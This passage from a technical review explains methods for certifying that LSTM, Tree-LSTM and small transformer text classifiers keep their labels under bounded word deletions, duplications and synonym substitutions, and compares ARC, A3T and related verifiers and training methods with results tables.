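In the swap example, r is "the to". With l = 1, reading "the" from the start state gives the missing state. The box for position i is the join of all entries for i in both tables. The second table adds no LSTM evaluations, because running the LSTM through a replacement string already produces every intermediate state.

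The 2021 paper's recurrence for G, repeated in Zhang's thesis, differs from this one in two ways. It has no term for replacements of length zero, so read literally it omits deletions and could miss variants. It also lets the next original word follow a half-finished replacement, which adds states that no variant reaches and loosens the bounds. Starting every replacement from the finished table avoids both problems. The formula does not show whether the software has the same gap.

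Averaging the boxes causes a further loss of precision. The box for position 1 may take its highest value from one variant and the box for position 2 from another, but interval arithmetic adds these values as if they could occur together. The variants may also have different lengths, so we need to bound the average separately for each possible length.

### Reading in both directions

A bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM) has a second LSTM that reads the text from the last word to the first. To bound its states, ARC runs a second time on the reversed text with reversed rules. If xᴿ is the reverse of x, the reversed rule has

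φᴿ(x) = φ(xᴿ) and fᴿ(x) = {zᴿ : z in f(xᴿ)}.

A rule that turns "this is" into "it is" becomes one that turns "is this" into "is it". Rules for deleting, substituting or duplicating a single word stay the same.

The two runs take about twice as much computation as one. Their final boxes together bound the input to the remaining layers, but the combined box also includes pairs that match the forward state of one variant with the backward state of another. A variant uses the same numbers of deletions and substitutions in both directions, so we only need to pair boxes with the same counts. Checking each of these pairs of boxes separately removes some of the false pairs.

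### Reading a tree

A Tree-LSTM follows the grammatical structure of a sentence. Each word is a leaf of a tree, and each inner node merges the states of its two children into one. The state at the root determines the label. A table entry H(S, v) now describes the subtree under a node v instead of a prefix, with exactly the transformations in S applied inside that subtree.

At a leaf, a substitution reads a synonym instead of the original word, and a duplication merges the word's state with itself. At an inner node, the transformations in S may fall in either subtree, so the recurrence considers every way of dividing them:

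H(S, v) = {Merge(h, g) : h in H(S′, v₁), g in H(S − S′, v₂)}, for every S′ contained in S,

where v₁ and v₂ are the children of v. For intervals, boxes again replace the sets and joins replace the unions.

Suppose that "to" and "the" form one subtree of "to the movie". Of the four ways to divide one deletion and one substitution between the root's children, only the one with the deletion in "to the" and the substitution in "movie" is possible, so a single merge of two boxes covers four variants.

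Deletions need an extra rule because removing a leaf moves its sibling up into the parent's place. A whole subtree can also be deleted if all its words are stop words and the budget allows that many deletions. With a budget of two, both "to" and "the" can be deleted, and the root's state becomes the state of "movie".

Trees take more computation because the transformations must be divided between children. A transformation with a budget of δ has δ + 1 possible counts, and there are (δ + 1)(δ + 2)/2 ways to divide those counts between two children. Two transformations with budgets of two each therefore have nine combinations of counts but need up to 36 merges at each inner node. With budgets of five, they have 36 combinations and need up to 441 merges. The computation still grows linearly with the size of the tree, but it grows with the square of the budget term.

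A certificate for a Tree-LSTM covers only the trees that these rules produce. In practice, a parser builds the tree from the sentence, and it may give the altered sentence a tree that the certificate does not cover.

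## Training networks that can be certified, and what the experiments found

ARC's bounds are loose on an ordinarily trained LSTM, but the upper bound U depends on the network's weights, so training can lower it. Certified training does this by including U in the loss.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Ordinary training lowers only the loss on the original texts. Certified training also lowers an upper bound on the worst loss over each text's variants. A common form of the loss for one text is

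(1 − λ) · (loss on x) + λ · (upper bound on the loss over S(x)),

where the weight λ lies between 0 and 1.

Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss. With two labels, this loss is log(1 + e^L), where L is the wrong label's score minus the correct label's. The loss increases with L, so if U is an upper bound on L over all variants, log(1 + e^U) is an upper bound on the loss for every variant. In the "great plot" example, the original text has L = −0.7 and interval arithmetic gave U = −0.2. The loss on the original text is therefore 0.40, and the upper bound is 0.60. With λ = 0.8, the mixed loss is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.56.

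The interval rules use only sums, products, minima, maxima and activation functions, so software can compute how U changes with each weight, just as it does for an ordinary loss. A training step then moves the weights in a direction that lowers the mixed loss. U can fall because the network's true worst loss falls or because the bound moves closer to that loss.

Training with the full bound from the start can produce a network that ignores the words. An untrained network has wide intervals, and giving every text the same scores is an easy way to narrow them. The bounds are then perfectly tight and the label never changes, but the network is right on only half of a balanced set with two labels.

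Zhang and colleagues therefore gradually raise λ and ε from zero, where ε controls the size of the boxes around a word's synonyms. If "great" is at 0.8 and "superb" at 1.0, for example, a half-size box runs from 0.8 to 0.9. For LSTMs on SST2, both rise over 16 passes through the data and stay at their maximum for 8 more. The largest λ was between 0.5 and 1.0 for LSTMs, but only between 0.05 and 0.10 for Tree-LSTMs.

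### Training on variants found by search

Adversarial training replaces the upper bound with a lower bound, the highest loss among the variants a search has tried. Suppose the highest loss among a text's variants is −0.4, but the worst variant the search finds has a loss of −0.9. Training then lowers the loss on that variant, but nothing limits the loss on the variants the search missed. A simpler method, data augmentation, adds random variants to the training data. Both methods work for any transformation and any network.

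A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, combines search with bounds:

1. Split the specification into transformations to search and transformations to bound.
2. Search the first group for the few variants with the highest loss.
3. For each of these variants, compute an upper bound on the loss over all the changes that the second group can make to it.
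4. Train on the largest of these bounds.

For "to the movie", the search might select "the movie" and "to movie". Intervals then cover replacing "movie" with "film" or "movies" in each. The resulting loss can guide training, but it isn't a certificate, because it may be lower than the true worst loss if the search missed the worst deletion. It may also be higher, because the intervals are loose.

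The split was manual. A3T bounded substitutions and searched everything else. Its bounds extend Huang and colleagues' convex hull to other changes that preserve length, such as swaps. Like the original hull, they require an affine first layer, so the experiments used convolutional networks. The table gives exhaustive accuracy in percent for three of the nine specifications. One version of A3T searched with HotFlip, and the other tried every variant in the searched group.

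| Data and permitted changes | Ordinary | Random variants | HotFlip | A3T, HotFlip | A3T, every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News characters: 2 swaps, 2 substitutions | 60.1 | 68.2 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| SST2 words: 2 duplications, 2 synonyms | 47.9 | 49.7 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 62.7 |
| SST2 characters: 1 insertion, 1 substitution | 24.4 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 44.7 | 55.2 |

A3T helped little on the news items, where HotFlip training already did well and the changes could affect only the first 35 characters. It helped most on the character-level film review task, though accuracy on unchanged sentences fell from 77.0% to 71.6% with the full search.

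Swaps and substitutions both preserve length, so Zhang and colleagues could also bound all of them. On AG News this gave 86.9%, as good as A3T. On character-level SST2 it cut accuracy on unchanged sentences from 77.0% to 58.8%, whereas A3T with the full search kept 70.2%. The effect on robustness is less clear. Bounding everything gave an exhaustive accuracy of 47.0%. The paper's table lists 35.2% for A3T with HotFlip and 48.7% for A3T with the full search, though the gain printed beside 48.7% implies 38.7% instead. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe 47.0% as much lower than either version of A3T.

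### ARC on film-review sentences

ARC can bound deletions and duplications as well as substitutions, so no transformation has to be left to search. In the main experiment of 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained LSTMs with 100-dimensional states on SST2 and allowed up to two stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Accuracy, unchanged text | HotFlip accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy | Certified accuracy |
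|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 71.9 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| Random variants | 84.0 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 5.5 |
| HotFlip | 84.0 | 78.7 | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| ARC | 82.5 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 72.5 |

ARC training raised certified accuracy by 67.9 points. Of that gain, 8.1 points reflect a more robust network, since exhaustive accuracy rose by that amount. The other 59.8 points came from tighter bounds, which shrank the gap between exhaustive and certified accuracy from 64.3 points to 4.5. Training on random variants made the network almost as robust as ARC training did, but left it nearly impossible to certify.

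The table also shows that accuracy under an attack is a poor measure of robustness for a network trained against that same attack. The HotFlip-trained LSTM has the highest HotFlip accuracy of the four, but the ARC-trained LSTM is more robust when we test every variant. The discrepancy is larger for a Bi-LSTM whose inputs can undergo up to two deletions and two duplications. HotFlip training raised its HotFlip accuracy from 72.5% to 79.1% but lowered its exhaustive accuracy from 65.5% to 55.7%.

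Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on other networks and changes. The Tree-LSTMs use SST, where there are five labels instead of two, which explains their lower accuracy. Each transformation has a budget of two, and each cell gives the result of ordinary training followed by that of ARC training:

| Network and permitted changes | Accuracy, unchanged text | Exhaustive accuracy | Certified accuracy |
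|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, deletions and synonyms | 84.6 → 82.5 | 68.9 → 77.0 | 4.6 → 72.5 |
| LSTM, duplications and synonyms | 84.6 → 80.2 | 55.1 → 64.0 | 0.6 → 58.7 |
| LSTM, deletions and duplications | 84.6 → 82.6 | 65.2 → 74.6 | 1.2 → 69.4 |
| Bi-LSTM, deletions and synonyms | 83.0 → 83.5 | 68.0 → 77.5 | 8.2 → 70.9 |
| Bi-LSTM, duplications and synonyms | 83.0 → 80.2 | 56.1 → 66.4 | 2.1 → 59.8 |
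| Bi-LSTM, deletions and duplications | 83.0 → 82.6 | 65.5 → 71.8 | 6.4 → 66.2 |
| Tree-LSTM, deletions and synonyms | 50.3 → 46.4 | 33.8 → 41.9 | 4.1 → 30.9 |
| Tree-LSTM, duplications and synonyms | 50.3 → 46.1 | 17.9 → 37.6 | 0.0 → 17.1 |
| Tree-LSTM, deletions and duplications | 50.3 → 46.5 | 25.7 → 40.0 | 0.0 → 19.2 |

(The certified figures in the second row come from Zhang's thesis, which corrects the 2021 paper.)

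Ordinary training leaves networks vulnerable to duplications. One LSTM correctly labelled "this is pretty dicey material" as negative, but labelled it positive when "is" became "becomes" and both "pretty" and the full stop appeared twice.

After ARC training, the gap between exhaustive and certified accuracy is 4.5 to 6.6 points for the LSTMs and Bi-LSTMs, but 11.0 to 20.8 points for the Tree-LSTMs. A likely reason is that the Tree-LSTMs were trained with a much smaller λ, so training did less to tighten the bounds. Merging boxes at every inner node may also loosen them.

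For film reviews, Zhang and colleagues wrote more specific rules that interchange phrases such as "this is" and "it is", drop "one of" before a superlative, double a question or exclamation mark, and allow two synonym substitutions. Under these rules, an ordinarily trained LSTM reached 71.0% exhaustive and 21.0% certified accuracy, and ARC training raised these to 77.1% and 74.2%. In this experiment, ARC training also kept more ordinary accuracy (82.3%) than training on random variants (79.2%) or training with HotFlip (79.6%).

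### Which changes the training needs to bound

A3T's split also works with ARC's bounds, so Zhang and colleagues could test which transformations matter most for certification. They bounded one transformation during training and tried every variant of the other. The results, with Zhang's corrections, are again percentages:

| Permitted changes | Bounded in training | Accuracy, unchanged text | Exhaustive accuracy | Certified accuracy |
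|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and synonyms | deletions only | 83.2 | 68.6 | 15.1 |
| Deletions and synonyms | synonyms only | 81.4 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| Deletions and synonyms | both | 82.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Duplications and synonyms | duplications only | 82.6 | 66.7 | 16.8 |
| Duplications and synonyms | synonyms only | 83.0 | 65.4 | 54.2 |
| Duplications and synonyms | both | 80.2 | 64.0 | 58.7 |

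Bounding the synonyms accounts for most of the certified accuracy. Without it, training does not directly constrain the boxes around synonyms, which certification must still propagate through the LSTM.

For duplications, the network that is easiest to certify is also the least robust of the three. Bounding both transformations gives the highest certified accuracy, but bounding only the duplications gives an exhaustive accuracy 2.7 points higher. The choice depends on whether it matters more to have a proof for each input or to be robust on more inputs.

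### Larger budgets and a corrected result

How far do the bounds hold up beyond the budgets used in training? The growth test described earlier, which raised the duplication and synonym budgets together, used the LSTM that ARC had trained for budgets of two. Zhang and colleagues published these percentages in 2021:

| Budget for each change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip accuracy | 71.2 | 70.0 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
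| Exhaustive accuracy | 67.3 | 64.0 | 61.9 | not computed | not computed |
| Certified accuracy | 63.7 | 55.4 | 49.5 | 45.0 | 41.7 |

Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average on one graphics processor. As the budgets rose from one to three, exhaustive accuracy fell by 5.4 points and certified accuracy by 14.2. The gap between them widened from 3.6 to 12.4 points, so most of the fall in certified accuracy came from looser bounds.

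Part of that looseness came from the software error mentioned earlier, which let some cases with three duplications into a budget of two. In his 2024 thesis, Zhang corrects the certified accuracy at that budget from 55.4% to 58.7%, though he still uses the old figure in the comparison with A3T. This LSTM's other accuracies are the same in both tables, so the correction seems to have changed only the bounds, cutting the gap from 8.6 points to 5.3. Zhang does not repeat the growth test, but if the error affected other budgets in the same way, the true fall in certified accuracy may be smaller than in the 2021 figures.

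### How ARC compares with other training methods

For deletions and synonyms, ARC's LSTM had an exhaustive accuracy of 77.0%, compared with 70.2% for a convolutional network trained with the HotFlip version of A3T. For duplications and synonyms, the figures were 64.0% and 57.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ARC trains more robust models.

This comparison changes the architecture as well as the training. Under ordinary training, the convolutional network was less robust, at 64.4% and 47.9%, than the LSTM, at 68.9% and 55.1%. ARC improved the LSTM by 8.1 and 8.9 points. A3T improved the convolutional network by 5.8 and 9.8 points, and the version of A3T that tried every variant improved it by 6.8 and 14.8. For duplications, the second figure in each pair, A3T improved its network more than ARC did, though only ARC can certify the result.

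Other comparisons allowed only synonym substitutions. One used Bi-LSTMs on IMDB and included Jia and colleagues' certified training and ASCC, a method from 2021 by Dong and colleagues. ASCC encloses each word's synonyms in a convex hull and uses gradients to search it for harmful points, so its training loss is a lower bound. ARC computed the certified accuracy in every row (all figures are percentages):

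| Training | Accuracy, unchanged text | Certified, budget 1 | Exhaustive, budget 1 | Certified, budget 2 | Exhaustive, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 76.8 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
| ASCC | 82.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.8 |
| ARC | 87.7 (budget 1), 86.3 (budget 2) | 77.8 | 82.6 | 71.0 | 78.2 |

ARC had an easier task than Jia's method and ASCC because it trained a separate network for each budget, while they each trained one network to withstand any number of substitutions. The results show that a network trained for a known small budget can be both more accurate and easier to certify within that budget, but not that ARC would do better without a limit on substitutions. Zhang and colleagues also kept ASCC's word embeddings fixed, although ASCC normally adjusts them during training.

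At a budget of two, ASCC's network is the most robust in the table, yet ARC can't certify it on any review. Huang and colleagues' convolutional network shows a weaker version of this pattern on SST2 with three substitutions allowed. Its exhaustive accuracy was 76.5%, close to the 77.9% of ARC's LSTM, but the ARC paper lists its certified accuracy as 44.5%, compared with 73.3% for the LSTM.

### How ARC compares with other verifiers

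POPQORN, which bounds the LSTM's gate products with planes, took 12.7 minutes per sentence, and ARC took 0.17 seconds, which makes ARC about 4,500 times faster. Zhang and colleagues ran both on the first 100 sentences of SST2 with up to three synonym substitutions:

| Network | Certified by ARC | Certified by POPQORN | POPQORN crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| ARC training | 67% | 22% | 45% |

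On the ordinarily trained network, POPQORN certified over five times as many sentences as ARC, even though it had to cover numerical balls large enough to contain the synonyms. Its planes keep dependencies that intervals lose, and ordinary training does not compensate for that loss. On the ARC-trained network, POPQORN's crashes make the comparison harder to interpret. If it had certified every sentence on which it crashed, it would have matched ARC's 67%. ARC's advantage also depends on training, so POPQORN, though slower, may be the better choice for an existing network that nobody can retrain.

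SAFER, a method from 2020, certifies a vote over randomly altered copies of a text. On IMDB, with SAFER's synonym lists and up to two substitutions, ARC certified 79.6% of reviews for an ARC-trained Bi-LSTM and SAFER certified 86.7%. For a Bi-LSTM trained on random variants, ARC certified 0.1% and SAFER certified 89.7%, so SAFER doesn't need a network with tight interval bounds.

The two percentages measure different guarantees. ARC's certificate is a proof about the network itself, while each SAFER certificate is about the vote and, in this experiment, had up to a 1% chance of being wrong. SAFER also needs thousands of random samples for each text and covers only word substitutions. Someone who needs certificates only for substitutions and can accept a small chance of error would get more of them from SAFER.

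### What certification costs in ordinary accuracy

ARC training changed accuracy on unchanged sentences by between +0.5 and −4.4 points in the main experiments. How much this matters depends on how often the network meets harmful variants. For deletions and synonyms, the ordinary LSTM is right on 84.6% of sentences in their original form and on 68.9% if each arrives in its worst variant. The ARC-trained LSTM is right on 82.5% and 77.0%. If a share p of sentences arrives in the worst variant, the two networks are equally accurate when

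84.6 − 15.7p = 82.5 − 5.5p,

which gives p ≈ 0.21. Below about one sentence in five, the ordinary LSTM makes fewer mistakes, although almost none of its answers come with a proof.

Training for unlimited substitutions seems to reduce accuracy more. *S-GBT* (2026) compares Bi-LSTMs with and without Jia and colleagues' interval training. On IMDB, interval training lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89.1% to 77.6%. On Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions and answers sorted into ten topics, it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 54.3%. Convolutional networks lost only 8.0 and 9.5 points, so recurrence probably makes the loss larger.

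ARC's results come from small networks, and its results for deletions and duplications come only from single sentences. The IMDB experiments used longer reviews but allowed only one or two synonym substitutions. Verifying a full review with several deletions would require many more joins and LSTM steps, and the published experiments don't show how tight the bounds would remain.

### Sensitivity penalties in 2025 and 2026

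Recent work on LSTMs has tried to avoid the accuracy cost by penalising a network's sensitivity instead of its interval bound. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix M. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the derivative of output i with respect to input j, in absolute value, anywhere in the permitted range. If each input j changes by dⱼ, output i changes by at most

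Σ Mᵢⱼ · |dⱼ|, summed over j.

For example, if an input has Mᵢⱼ = 2 and changes by 0.2, the output can change by at most 0.4. Training adds the sum of all entries of M to the ordinary loss, which pushes every sensitivity down. *S-GBT* also penalizes how fast the derivatives change.

For an LSTM, these formulas describe one step of the network, and *S-GBT* computes its penalty only for the last step in each reading direction. The penalty limits how strongly the final output responds to the last word read and the previous state. A certificate for a whole text would also need to bound how much earlier words affect that state.

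Both papers report "certified" accuracies that appear to be attack accuracies. *S-GBT* gets its figures by running three attacks on 1,000 texts that the network had classified correctly. Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval training, but the *S-GBT* table lists the same values for a Bi-LSTM as accuracy under particle swarm optimisation. Attack accuracy can exceed the true exhaustive accuracy, so these figures aren't comparable with ARC's 71.0% or 77.8%.

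The choice of texts also affects the comparison within *S-GBT*. Its own Bi-LSTM scores up to 89.8% under attack on Yahoo! Answers but only 66.4% on unchanged texts, because the attacked sample leaves out texts that the network already gets wrong. The other defences all score lower under attack than on unchanged texts, which suggests that their scores under attack may count those errors. If so, part of the reported improvement comes from calculating the scores differently.

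Bouri and Saoud also say that ARC is effective only up to two word substitutions. Certified accuracy fell steadily as the budgets rose in the growth test, which supports the general concern. But ARC certified 73.3% on SST2 with three synonym substitutions, which doesn't fit a strict limit of two. *S-GBT* repeats the criticism in a milder form but doesn't test ARC.

Neither penalty covers deletions, which *S-GBT* leaves to future work. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) addresses edit distance, which includes insertions and deletions.

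## Why attention is harder, and what has been done for transformers

ARC needs a network that carries a fixed-size state from one word to the next. Transformers, the networks used in large language models, have no such state. They use attention, which can compute the output at one position in the text directly from many other positions.

### Attention and its stored keys and values

An attention layer multiplies the embedding eᵢ at each position by three trained matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value:

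qᵢ = W_q eᵢ, kᵢ = W_k eᵢ, vᵢ = W_v eᵢ.

The score qₙ · kᵢ measures how relevant position i is to position n. The output at position n is an average of the values, weighted by these scores:

Σ vᵢ · exp(qₙ · kᵢ) / Σ exp(qₙ · kᵢ),

where both sums run over the positions that n may read. The softmax function computes the weights, which are positive and sum to one. If three words have exp(qₙ · kᵢ) equal to 1, 1 and 2, their weights are ¼, ¼ and ½. With values 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the output is 0.7. Most layers have several heads, each of which does this calculation with its own matrices.

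Every position in a bidirectional transformer such as BERT attends to the whole text, while position n in a left-to-right transformer such as GPT-3 attends only to positions 1 to n. When a left-to-right model processes "to the movie" and then "to the film", its computations at "to" and "the" are identical, however many layers it has, so we can store these results. In a bidirectional model, the output at "to" depends on the third word, and so do the keys and values of the next layer. Zhang concludes that ARC cannot be extended to bidirectional transformers. ARC can handle a single-layer Bi-LSTM because the Bi-LSTM's two passes don't depend on each other.

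Storing a prefix takes more memory for attention than for an LSTM. An LSTM condenses the prefix into two vectors, whereas an attention layer needs the keys and values of all the earlier words, because each new query gives those words new weights. With keys and values of 64 numbers each, one head needs 2,560 numbers for a 20-word prefix and 128 more for each additional word. The earlier queries don't need to be stored, although Zhang lists them, because the output at position n uses only qₙ.

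### A deletion changes the position encodings

The weighted average does not depend on the order of the words it combines. Transformers therefore add a position encoding pᵢ to each word's embedding tᵢ, so that eᵢ = tᵢ + pᵢ. Verifiers that allow only substitutions can treat this sum as fixed for each word, but a deletion moves later words to new positions, which changes their sums.

Suppose the embeddings are 0.2 for "to" and 0.4 for "the", and the position encodings are 0.3 for position 1 and 0.1 for position 2. In "to the", each word's embedding and encoding add up to 0.5. If we delete "to", then "the" moves to position 1 and its sum becomes 0.7. A verifier that reused the old sums would put 0.5 in the table for either deletion, so it could certify a false statement.

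Zhang keeps the two parts separate and adds them only when needed:

eᵢ,ⱼ = tⱼ + pᵢ,

where j is the word's place in the original text and i is its place in the variant. ARC's table already records both numbers, and each entry has a single i, so the encoding adds no width to the box. For example, with up to two deletions earlier in the text, the tenth word can end up at position 8, 9 or 10, but each of these positions belongs to a different table entry.

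### How one substitution becomes two

Zhang illustrates a second obstacle with the text "A B", in which "A" may become "a", "B" may become "b", and the budget is one. Let the stored value be 0 for each capital letter and 1 for each small one. The table entry for exactly one substitution then contains two lists of values:

| Variant | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| a B | 1 | 0 |
| A b | 0 | 1 |
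| Join | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

The join also contains the list (1, 1), which belongs to "a b", a text with two substitutions. Suppose both words get equal weight and the loss is the output minus 0.8. Both permitted variants then have an output of 0.5 and a loss of −0.3. But the box allows an output of 1 and a loss of 0.2, so certification fails. Stored keys cause the same problem.

A recurrent network avoids this error because it combines the words before the join. If it stored only the running average, the state would be 0.5 for both variants, and their join would be a single point.

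In longer texts, a box around the stored lists of keys and values no longer limits the number of substitutions. A 20-word sentence with four synonyms per word has 80 variants with exactly one substitution. Together, these variants include the original word and all four synonyms at every position, so a box around their lists covers all 5²⁰ combinations. Zhang considers recording the last k transformations instead of only the latest, but this multiplies the running time for a text of N words by a factor of order Nᵏ⁻¹, or about 400 with 20 words and k = 3.

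### Rewriting one attention layer as two recurrences

Zhang instead rewrites attention so that each step depends only on the previous one. Fix the query qₙ and write sᵢ for the score qₙ · kᵢ. Let gᵢ be the logarithm of the total weight of the first i words, before normalisation, and let fᵢ be the weighted average of their values:

gᵢ = log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sᵢ))

fᵢ = (v₁ · exp(s₁) + … + vᵢ · exp(sᵢ)) / exp(gᵢ)

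At i = n, the second formula is the attention output. To add word i, we combine the old average, which has weight exp(gᵢ₋₁), with the new value, which has weight exp(sᵢ):

fᵢ = (fᵢ₋₁ · exp(gᵢ₋₁) + vᵢ · exp(sᵢ)) / (exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(sᵢ)).

Because exp(a)/(exp(a) + exp(b)) equals σ(a − b), where σ is the sigmoid, this gives two recurrences:

gᵢ = log(exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(sᵢ))

fᵢ = vᵢ · σ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁) + fᵢ₋₁ · σ(gᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ)

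They start from g₁ = s₁ and f₁ = v₁. In the three-word example above, the average is 0.2 after the first word. The second word has equal weight, so the average becomes 0.4. The third word weighs as much as the first two together, which gives 0.7, as before. To avoid very large exponentials, the software computes gᵢ as max(gᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) + log(1 + exp(−|gᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ|)).

ARC can now store boxes for f and g instead of lists of keys and values. The update for f needs some care, because its two sigmoids always sum to one and interval arithmetic ignores this. If vᵢ and fᵢ₋₁ are both exactly 1 and each sigmoid lies in [0.4, 0.6], the plain formula gives [0.8, 1.2]. Zhang therefore computes intervals for two equivalent forms and keeps their intersection:

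fᵢ = fᵢ₋₁ + (vᵢ − fᵢ₋₁) · σ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁)

fᵢ = vᵢ + (fᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ) · σ(gᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ)

Both forms give exactly 1 in this case, but they can also be looser than the plain formula. If vᵢ and fᵢ₋₁ both lie in [0, 1], the two forms give [−0.6, 1.6] and the plain formula gives [0, 1.2], although a weighted average of them must stay in [0, 1]. A tighter rule averages the two lower ends, using whichever limit of the sigmoid gives the smaller result, and averages the two upper ends, using whichever limit gives the larger. Zhang suggests zonotopes as a future improvement, since they could record that the sigmoids sum to one.

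### The cost of using the last word's query

The recurrences process the words in order, but every score uses the query of the last word. An LSTM's state after "to the" doesn't depend on the next word. The values of f and g after "to the" differ between "to the movie" and "to the film" because the two texts end with different queries. One attention layer is therefore equivalent to a pair of recurrences only when the last word and its position are fixed.

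A change in length also alters the query, because it includes a position encoding. With up to two duplications, a 20-word text can end at position 20, 21 or 22. If the last word has four synonyms, there are up to 15 queries. Filling a separate table for each query keeps the precision but multiplies the work by up to 15.

Putting all the queries in one box requires only one table but loosens the bounds. Suppose the query is a single number in [1, 3] and two words both have key 1. Their scores are always equal, so each word has weight ½. But interval arithmetic puts both scores in [1, 3] and their difference in [−2, 2], so it bounds each weight only between 0.12 and 0.88. Zhang's derivation takes the query as given and leaves open whether to put all the queries in one box.

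The amount of computation rises again if every position needs an output, as happens when a second attention layer follows. Each position has its own query, so the recurrences must start again for each one. A 20-word text then takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps instead of 20. The second layer's keys also depend on whole prefixes instead of single words, and the proof of equivalence covers only one layer.

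In a one-layer model that classifies from the last position, it makes no difference whether attention runs left to right or in both directions. The last position attends to the whole text either way, so the same two recurrences compute its output. Left-to-right models would first have an advantage with two layers.

### The test on film-review sentences

Zhang tested the method on SST2 with up to two duplications and two synonym substitutions. The network had one left-to-right attention layer with two heads, and two further layers that classified the last output. All figures are percentages:

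| Training | Accuracy, unchanged text | Exhaustive accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.90 | 63.32 | 9.06 |
| Random variants | 80.51 | 67.33 | 8.95 |
| HotFlip | 79.79 | 71.22 | 14.22 |
| ARC | 79.19 | 72.71 | 64.80 |

The preprint *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) reports the same theorem and figures and calls the method ARC-Tran.

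ARC training raised certified accuracy by 55.7 points but exhaustive accuracy by only 9.4, so most of the gain came from tighter bounds, as with LSTMs. It lowered accuracy on unchanged text by 0.7 points. HotFlip training made the network almost as robust, but the verifier could not prove most of that robustness.

For the same changes, ARC's LSTM had an exhaustive accuracy of 64.0% and a certified accuracy of 58.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the transformer may be more robust than the LSTM or easier to verify. After ARC training, the figures support only the first explanation. The transformer's exhaustive accuracy is 8.7 points higher, but the gap between its exhaustive and certified accuracy is also larger, at 7.9 points compared with 5.3 for the LSTM. After ordinary training, the transformer was easier to verify, with a certified accuracy of 9.06% compared with 0.6% for the LSTM.

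The results are preliminary. The experiment included duplications, which shift later words and so test the new position encodings, but no deletions. The network also lacked layer normalization, which most transformers use. This operation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by roughly their standard deviation. Interval arithmetic would treat the divisor as independent of the coordinates used to compute it, and Zhang leaves finding a suitable rule to future work. Computing attention one word at a time is also slower on graphics processors than the usual matrix multiplication.

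Evidence from another task also suggests that LSTMs can be harder to verify than transformers. *STR-Cert* (2024) certifies networks that read text in images against changes in the pixels. Certification took 14 seconds per image for a vision transformer, 49 seconds for a model with one LSTM layer, and 92 seconds for a model with two. As the permitted change grew, the share of images certified fell faster for the LSTM models, which the paper attributes to the products inside LSTM cells.

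### Bounding the products inside attention

Other verifiers bound attention without storing prefixes. They have to handle the product of queries and keys, which gives the scores, and the product of softmax weights and values. Both factors can vary in each product.

The softmax has a simple interval rule. A weight is smallest when its own score is at its lower end and the other scores are at their upper ends. With two scores in [0, 1], each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The rule is loose because it allows both weights to be 0.73 at once.

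For the products, the standard approach uses planes, as POPQORN does for LSTM gates. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, credit Shi and colleagues with the first verifier for transformers, published in 2020. It encloses each product xy between two planes and substitutes them backwards through the network. If x and y are at least l_x and l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives the lower plane

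xy ≥ l_y · x + l_x · y − l_x · l_y.

The same argument with the upper limits u_x and u_y gives a second one:

xy ≥ u_y · x + u_x · y − u_x · u_y.

For x and y in [0, 1], the two lower planes are 0 and x + y − 1. Both lie ¼ below the product xy on average. The plane 0 is exact at x = y = 0 and too low by 1 at x = y = 1, while the reverse is true of x + y − 1. Shi and colleagues' main method always uses the plane 0.

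For each product, Huang and colleagues instead mix the two planes, using gradient descent to choose a mixture that improves the final bound, much as PROVER does for LSTMs. In the example, the mixtures are λ(x + y − 1) for λ between 0 and 1. A second version of the method draws a curved surface below the product and uses the surface's tangent planes. For the unit square, the surface is t(t − 1)/2 with t = x + y, which lies only ⅙ below the product on average.

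They tested both versions on BERT-like classifiers with up to three attention layers, four heads and 256-dimensional hidden vectors. The embedding of one word at a time could move within a ball. The table gives the mean certified radius, measured as ordinary Euclidean distance, for reviews from Yelp and SST:

| Data | Layers | Shi and colleagues' planes | Tangent planes | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
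| Yelp | 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 |
| SST | 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 |
| SST | 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 |
| SST | 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 |

Mixtures increased the mean radius by 0.5% to 9%. For three layers, the new methods took up to 100 seconds to check one radius, compared with up to 21 seconds for the older planes. In the experiments, the approach certified a larger radius in more than 85% of cases. This is a weaker result than the one claimed in the paper's introduction, that the approach verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot.

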